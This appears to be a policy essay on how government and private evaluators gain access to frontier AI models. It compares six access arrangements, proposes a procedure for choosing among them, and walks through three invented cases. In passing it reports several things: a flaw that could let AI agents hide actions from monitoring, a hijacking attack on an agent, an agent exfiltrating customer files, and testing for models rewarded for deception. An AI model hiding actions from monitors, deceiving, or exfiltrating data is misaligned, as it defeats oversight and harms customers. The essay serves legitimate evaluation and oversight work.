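A law could protect the centre by giving its director a fixed term and requiring it to publish its conclusions. As of May, lawmakers had drafted legislation to give it permanent legal standing but had not passed any. Until such a law passes, I would trust a finding more if an American institute and a private evaluator had reached it separately than if it came from either alone.

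### Money and staff

The American centre receives $10 million a year. At the prices Brundage and colleagues estimate, that would pay for 17 to 33 basic audits, or at most ten of the more thorough kind, with nothing left for research. METR alone attracted new commitments worth about seven times the centre's annual funding in six months.

A government institute's shortage of money and staff is a political choice rather than an inherent weakness of governments. The British institute has about £66 million a year, according to Reporter.gr's *ΗΠΑ*. A small institute can also borrow specialists from other agencies, as the TRAINS Taskforce does, or leave routine audits to licensed private verifiers and keep its own staff for work that needs classified knowledge. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the American centre more money and support, which is welcome, though a developer that helps its examiner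 win a bigger budget may hope for goodwill in return.

### Foreign developers' distrust

A developer may trust its own government with an unreleased model but not another government. Chinese companies have an obvious reason not to send their models to an American centre that works with national security agencies. American developers may have similar but milder worries when the European Commission asks for source code. The White House's request to withhold models from AISI suggests that even close allies don't fully trust each other with the newest models.

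Governments can test foreign models once they are on sale, and they can run open-weight models on their own machines. For unreleased models, secure enclaves like the one in the Gemini trial could reduce how much trust is required. An enclave would not have helped AISI with Mythos 5.1, however, because the instruction was not to share the model at all.

### Secrecy towards the public

The American centre has stopped publishing its research, and in August members of Congress began asking why. By contrast, the US road safety agency crash-tests cars and publishes the data. Customers who hear that the government has completed more than 40 evaluations learn nothing from that about the model they use.

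Some secrecy is unavoidable when a model's answers are themselves dangerous. But an institute can usually publish which version it tested, how long the testing lasted, what access it had and what it concluded, while keeping the questions and answers secret. AISI's published figures on how often Astra exceeded its limits, for example, would not help an attacker.

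## Which arrangement suits which kind of evaluation?

A government institute can test a model through the developer's API or have the model run in a classified building. Private evaluators have a similar range of choices. Six arrangements cover most of what evaluators and developers have tried.

With a public API, the evaluator uses the released model as any customer would. A restricted API gives access to a special version, such as a helpful-only model or an unreleased checkpoint. The other four arrangements are a supervised visit to the developer's offices, embedded staff, a secure enclave, and a government facility where the model runs on the state's computers.

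The scores below are rough judgements of how these arrangements worked up to late 2026. "High" is always good.

| Arrangement | Protection of weights | Protection of the test | Depth | Speed to start | Contact with staff | Freedom to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public API | High | Medium | Low | High | Low | High |
| Restricted API | High | Low | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Supervised visit | High | Low | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
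| Embedded staff | Medium | Low | High | Low | High | Medium |
| Secure enclave | Medium | High | Medium | Low | Low | Medium |
| Government facility | Medium | High | Medium | Low | Low | Low |

**Protection of weights.** With either kind of API, the weights stay on the developer's servers. Visitors get closer to the weights, but they are escorted and use devices that stay in the building. Embedded staff keep their accounts for much longer than visitors do, and Hurel and colleagues warn that stolen credentials and accounts left open make every other risk worse. An enclave or a government facility often requires another copy of the weights, and the security of that copy depends on someone else's chips or guards.

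Access arrangements differ in how well they keep test questions secret from the developer. A developer can record questions sent through a public API, but may not notice them among its customers' prompts. With a restricted API, it knows exactly who is sending them. Visitors and embedded staff run their tests on the developer's own computers. Enclaves and government facilities can hide the questions from the developer altogether.

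**Depth.** A public API gives evaluators only the answers of the version customers use, while a restricted one can add raw reasoning, fine-tuning and versions without safeguards. Evaluators who visit the developer can also study internal code. Reuters reports that during their summer pilot at OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research found a flaw that could have let AI agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. Staff embedded at the company have more time to investigate such findings in its records. Enclaves and government facilities can give evaluators access to a model's activations if the right tools are installed, but evaluators learn little about the company there.

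A public API is the quickest arrangement to start, since anyone can begin using one within minutes, but only after the model's release. A restricted API or a visit can start within days if the contract is ready. Embedding takes longer. OpenAI promised it in September 2026, and Transluce's pilot was due to start nearly three months later. For an enclave, both sides have to review code and adapt their software, and a government facility may need security clearances as well as a copy of the model.

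Public API users normally have no contact with the developer's staff. Evaluators with a restricted API can send questionnaires, visitors can meet the staff the developer makes available, and embedded evaluators may talk to employees every day. An enclave needs engineers to set it up but gives the evaluator no right to question them. Few of a developer's engineers have the clearance to help in a classified facility.

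Government institutes can work more closely with developers outside such facilities. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025), early access to ChatGPT Agent helped CAISI understand the system's architecture. CAISI later found two flaws in the product and at first thought attackers couldn't exploit them. It then combined them with a technique for hijacking the agent, and the full attack worked about half the time.

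**Freedom to publish** depends more on the contract than on the technology. Public API users need no approval, though they must accept the terms of service. Developers usually review reports based on restricted API access. Visitors may be limited to a summary, as METR and Redwood were at OpenAI. Embedded evaluators' rights to publish vary widely, and enclave users can publish only what the two sides agree to release. A government may classify its results.

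Adding up the scores would be misleading because the public API has the most "High" scores but is useless for testing a model before release.

### A selection procedure

A better way to choose is to start with what the evaluation is supposed to find out:

1. Name the claim to be tested, precisely enough that some observation would contradict it.
2. Find the least access that could refute the claim.
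3. List what each side needs to hide from the other.
4. Discard any arrangement that gives too little access or exposes either side's secrets.
5. Choose among the rest by time and cost.

If no arrangement works for both sides, either the developer has to reveal a secret or delay the release, or the evaluator has to reveal its test or settle for a narrower claim. The published report should explain what the evaluator could not check as a result.

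The second step needs care, because some access could refute a claim in principle but rarely would in practice. Suppose, with invented figures, that a claim has a 50% chance of being true. If it is false, prompting has a 30% chance of revealing this, and training records have an 80% chance. When the evaluator finds nothing wrong, the probability that the claim is true rises to

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.7) ≈ 59% with prompting, or 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2) ≈ 83% with the records.

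The least access should therefore mean the least that has a good chance of exposing a false claim.

The three cases below are also invented.

### A biology test two weeks before release

Suppose a developer claims that its new model, even without safeguards, gives no useful help with making a virus more transmissible. An evaluator has 300 questions and ten working days to test this. One correct, detailed answer to a hard question could refute the claim, so the evaluator only needs to be able to prompt a helpful-only version of the model with the filters off.

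The developer has to keep that version away from people who might misuse it, and the evaluator has to keep its hazardous questions secret. The public API is no use before release, and a restricted API, a visit or embedding would let the developer record the questions. An enclave or a government facility could protect both sides' secrets, but neither is ready, and preparing an enclave would take 15 working days.

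The developer could postpone the release. If it refuses, the evaluator has to compromise by accepting a restricted API and a promise that the developer won't log the questions. The evaluator sends 240 of its questions, which it won't use again, and withholds the 60 most hazardous. Asking for extensive documents about the model would help little because, as Charnock and colleagues point out, evaluators in a hurry are unlikely to have time to use them.

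The report must state that nobody tested the model on the 60 withheld questions. The model's score on the other 240 is a poor predictor of how it would do on these, because the evaluator chose the 60 for their danger and not at random. The evaluator also couldn't check whether the developer kept its promise about logging, or whether fine-tuning would have improved the model's answers.

### A claim that training did not reward deception

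The second developer claims that training never rewarded its model for deception. Apollo Research is assessing a similar claim at OpenAI.

Prompting a model can't refute the claim that it was never rewarded for deception in training. A model that lies to a tester may have picked up the habit from the text it trained on, without being rewarded for it. The evaluator needs records of what the model did in training and what reward it received. One clearly deceptive answer with a high reward would refute the claim.

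The developer wants to protect its training method, while the evaluator needs to hide little except which records it plans to sample. Deeper access to the model, which Charnock and colleagues suggest as an alternative for companies reluctant to share information, wouldn't work here because the weights don't record which answers earned a reward. The evaluator could search the training records through an enclave, but couldn't use it to ask an engineer what an unclear reward was for. That leaves a visit or embedding, so the developer has to let the evaluator see its training method.

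Brundage and colleagues describe how companies planning a merger use "clean teams", whose members see confidential material but stay out of decisions where it could create a conflict of interest. The evaluator could limit what it loses by setting up a similar team and keeping that team's members off projects with the developer's rivals.

Suppose the records cover 10 million training attempts and the evaluator reads 2,000 at random. If training rewarded deception in one attempt in 1,000, the chance of finding at least one example is

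1 − 0.999^2,000 ≈ 86%.

If the rate is one in 10,000, the chance of finding at least one example in a sample of 2,000 attempts falls to 18%, even though the full records would contain about 1,000. Reading 2,000 attempts at three minutes each takes 100 hours, and the evaluator will need more time to ask about the suspicious ones. Embedding the evaluator for several weeks therefore makes more sense than a short visit.

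The report must state that the sample could have missed rare rewards for deception, and that the evaluator couldn't confirm that the records were complete. A lie subtle enough to fool the system that assigned the rewards might also have fooled the evaluator.

Readers may also have trouble checking the conclusion. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026) raises this concern about Apollo's work because OpenAI can limit which supporting evidence becomes public. The report should therefore identify any conclusion that depends on unpublished records.

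### An inquiry after an incident

An AI agent working inside a third developer's systems has copied customers' files to an outside server. The developer says the fault was limited to that agent. A log showing another agent doing the same would refute the claim, so the investigators need many agents' logs and staff who can explain them.

The developer has to protect customers' data, unfixed security flaws and legally privileged documents. A lawsuit would make it even more cautious. ITPro reports that California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and that the state's attorney general alleged 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". The investigators want to hide which leads they are following and which employees have spoken to them in confidence. METR proposed in October that developers allow private staff interviews, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level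 Access In AI Safety Push*.

Neither kind of API would show what the agents did in the past. An enclave is a poor fit because the investigators don't yet know what they will need to ask. A government facility would hold the model but not the company's logs. A supervised visit can begin sooner than embedding, before the company overwrites logs or people forget details. The investigators can extend the visit if the first evidence raises new questions, as happened in the Hugging Face investigation.

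Both sides compromise. The developer lets the investigators search its logs but masks customers' details. The investigators work on the developer's computers, where the developer can see what they search for, and agree not to publish details of security flaws until the developer has fixed them.

They must state in their report that they saw no privileged papers, that the masking may have hidden something relevant, and that they relied on the developer to supply complete logs. If they leave before the repairs are finished, they can't say whether the repairs work. The pilot review at OpenAI had this limit too. Reuters reports that OpenAI told METR and Redwood it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but the two organizations had not verified the fixes.

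### How the procedure compares with two published proposals

Hurel and colleagues' 2026 paper for RUSI supports the procedure's second step, recommending that evaluators request only the access they need and that developers match access to the evaluation's purpose. But it deliberately leaves "sufficient access" undefined, so it offers little help when the two sides disagree about how much is needed. Under the procedure, access is insufficient if no result the evaluator could obtain with it would contradict the claim.

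The RUSI paper also gives much less weight to the evaluator's secrets. The protections it recommends include logging and reviewing evaluators' sessions and examining the pattern of their queries. These measures would do little harm in the training case, but in the biology case they would show the developer the questions the evaluator is trying to hide. The paper doesn't cover evaluations by government regulators, so it offers little guidance on when to use a government facility.

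However, the fourth step has a weakness. Hurel and colleagues found some risk in every type of access, so a developer that rejected every arrangement with any risk of exposure would have none left. The two sides have to decide which threats are serious enough to rule an arrangement out.

In their 2025 paper, Tlaie and Farrell rate threats on two five-point scales, one for the attacker's resources and one for how much the threat depends on deliberate intent. An API key accidentally posted online is at the bottom of both scales, and espionage by a state is at the top of both. Keys that expire quickly are a good defence against accidental leaks. A developer worried about espionage could reasonably refuse to make another copy of its weights.

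Tlaie and Farrell prefer on-site evaluation because it gives the developer full control over access to the weights and training data. The procedure also leads to on-site evaluation in the training and incident cases, but not in the biology case, where it would expose the questions.

They thought on-site evaluation was not feasible in 2025, partly because governments might suspect foreign inspectors of spying and AI has no equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency. They recommended voluntary visits and secure remote testing in the meantime. The visits to OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 show that on-site work is feasible when the developer invites the evaluator, but not that governments would accept compulsory foreign inspections.

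The paper also matches the depth of access to the type of risk, with API access for overt bias and deeper access for deception. The specific claim being tested is a better guide to how much access an evaluator needs. For example, an evaluator can refute "this model never lies to users" by catching it in one lie through an API, but even full access to the weights wouldn't show whether training had rewarded lying.

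### Why actual choices differ

Developers and evaluators tend to keep using APIs because they already have the software and contracts for them. Charnock and colleagues note that developers may lack staff with the experience or time to set up the safeguards for deeper access. If an enclave takes 30 working days to set up and two more for each test, while a restricted API takes five days to arrange for each test, the enclave saves time only after the tenth test, so a developer that plans one release at a time would never have a reason to build it.

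Bargaining power affects the choice of arrangement, starting with who picks the evaluator. NDTV reports that experts worry about evaluators' independence because Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own reviewers. A developer can also insist on a narrow claim, which requires less access to test. Employees could tell the evaluator that a different claim matters more. Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale told NPR that employees "help you find your blind spots", but the developer can restrict whom the evaluator talks to.

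Evaluators are also scarce. If a test through a restricted API takes three people 13 days, Apollo's team could run about 13 such tests in the time it is due to spend embedded at OpenAI. An evaluator may reasonably choose the 13 tests, even if embedding would better check the most important claim.

Developers often share the same few evaluators, which adds to the risk of leaks. Charnock and colleagues warn that people who review several companies could unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. A developer worried about this may offer only API access, even if it has no misconduct to hide.
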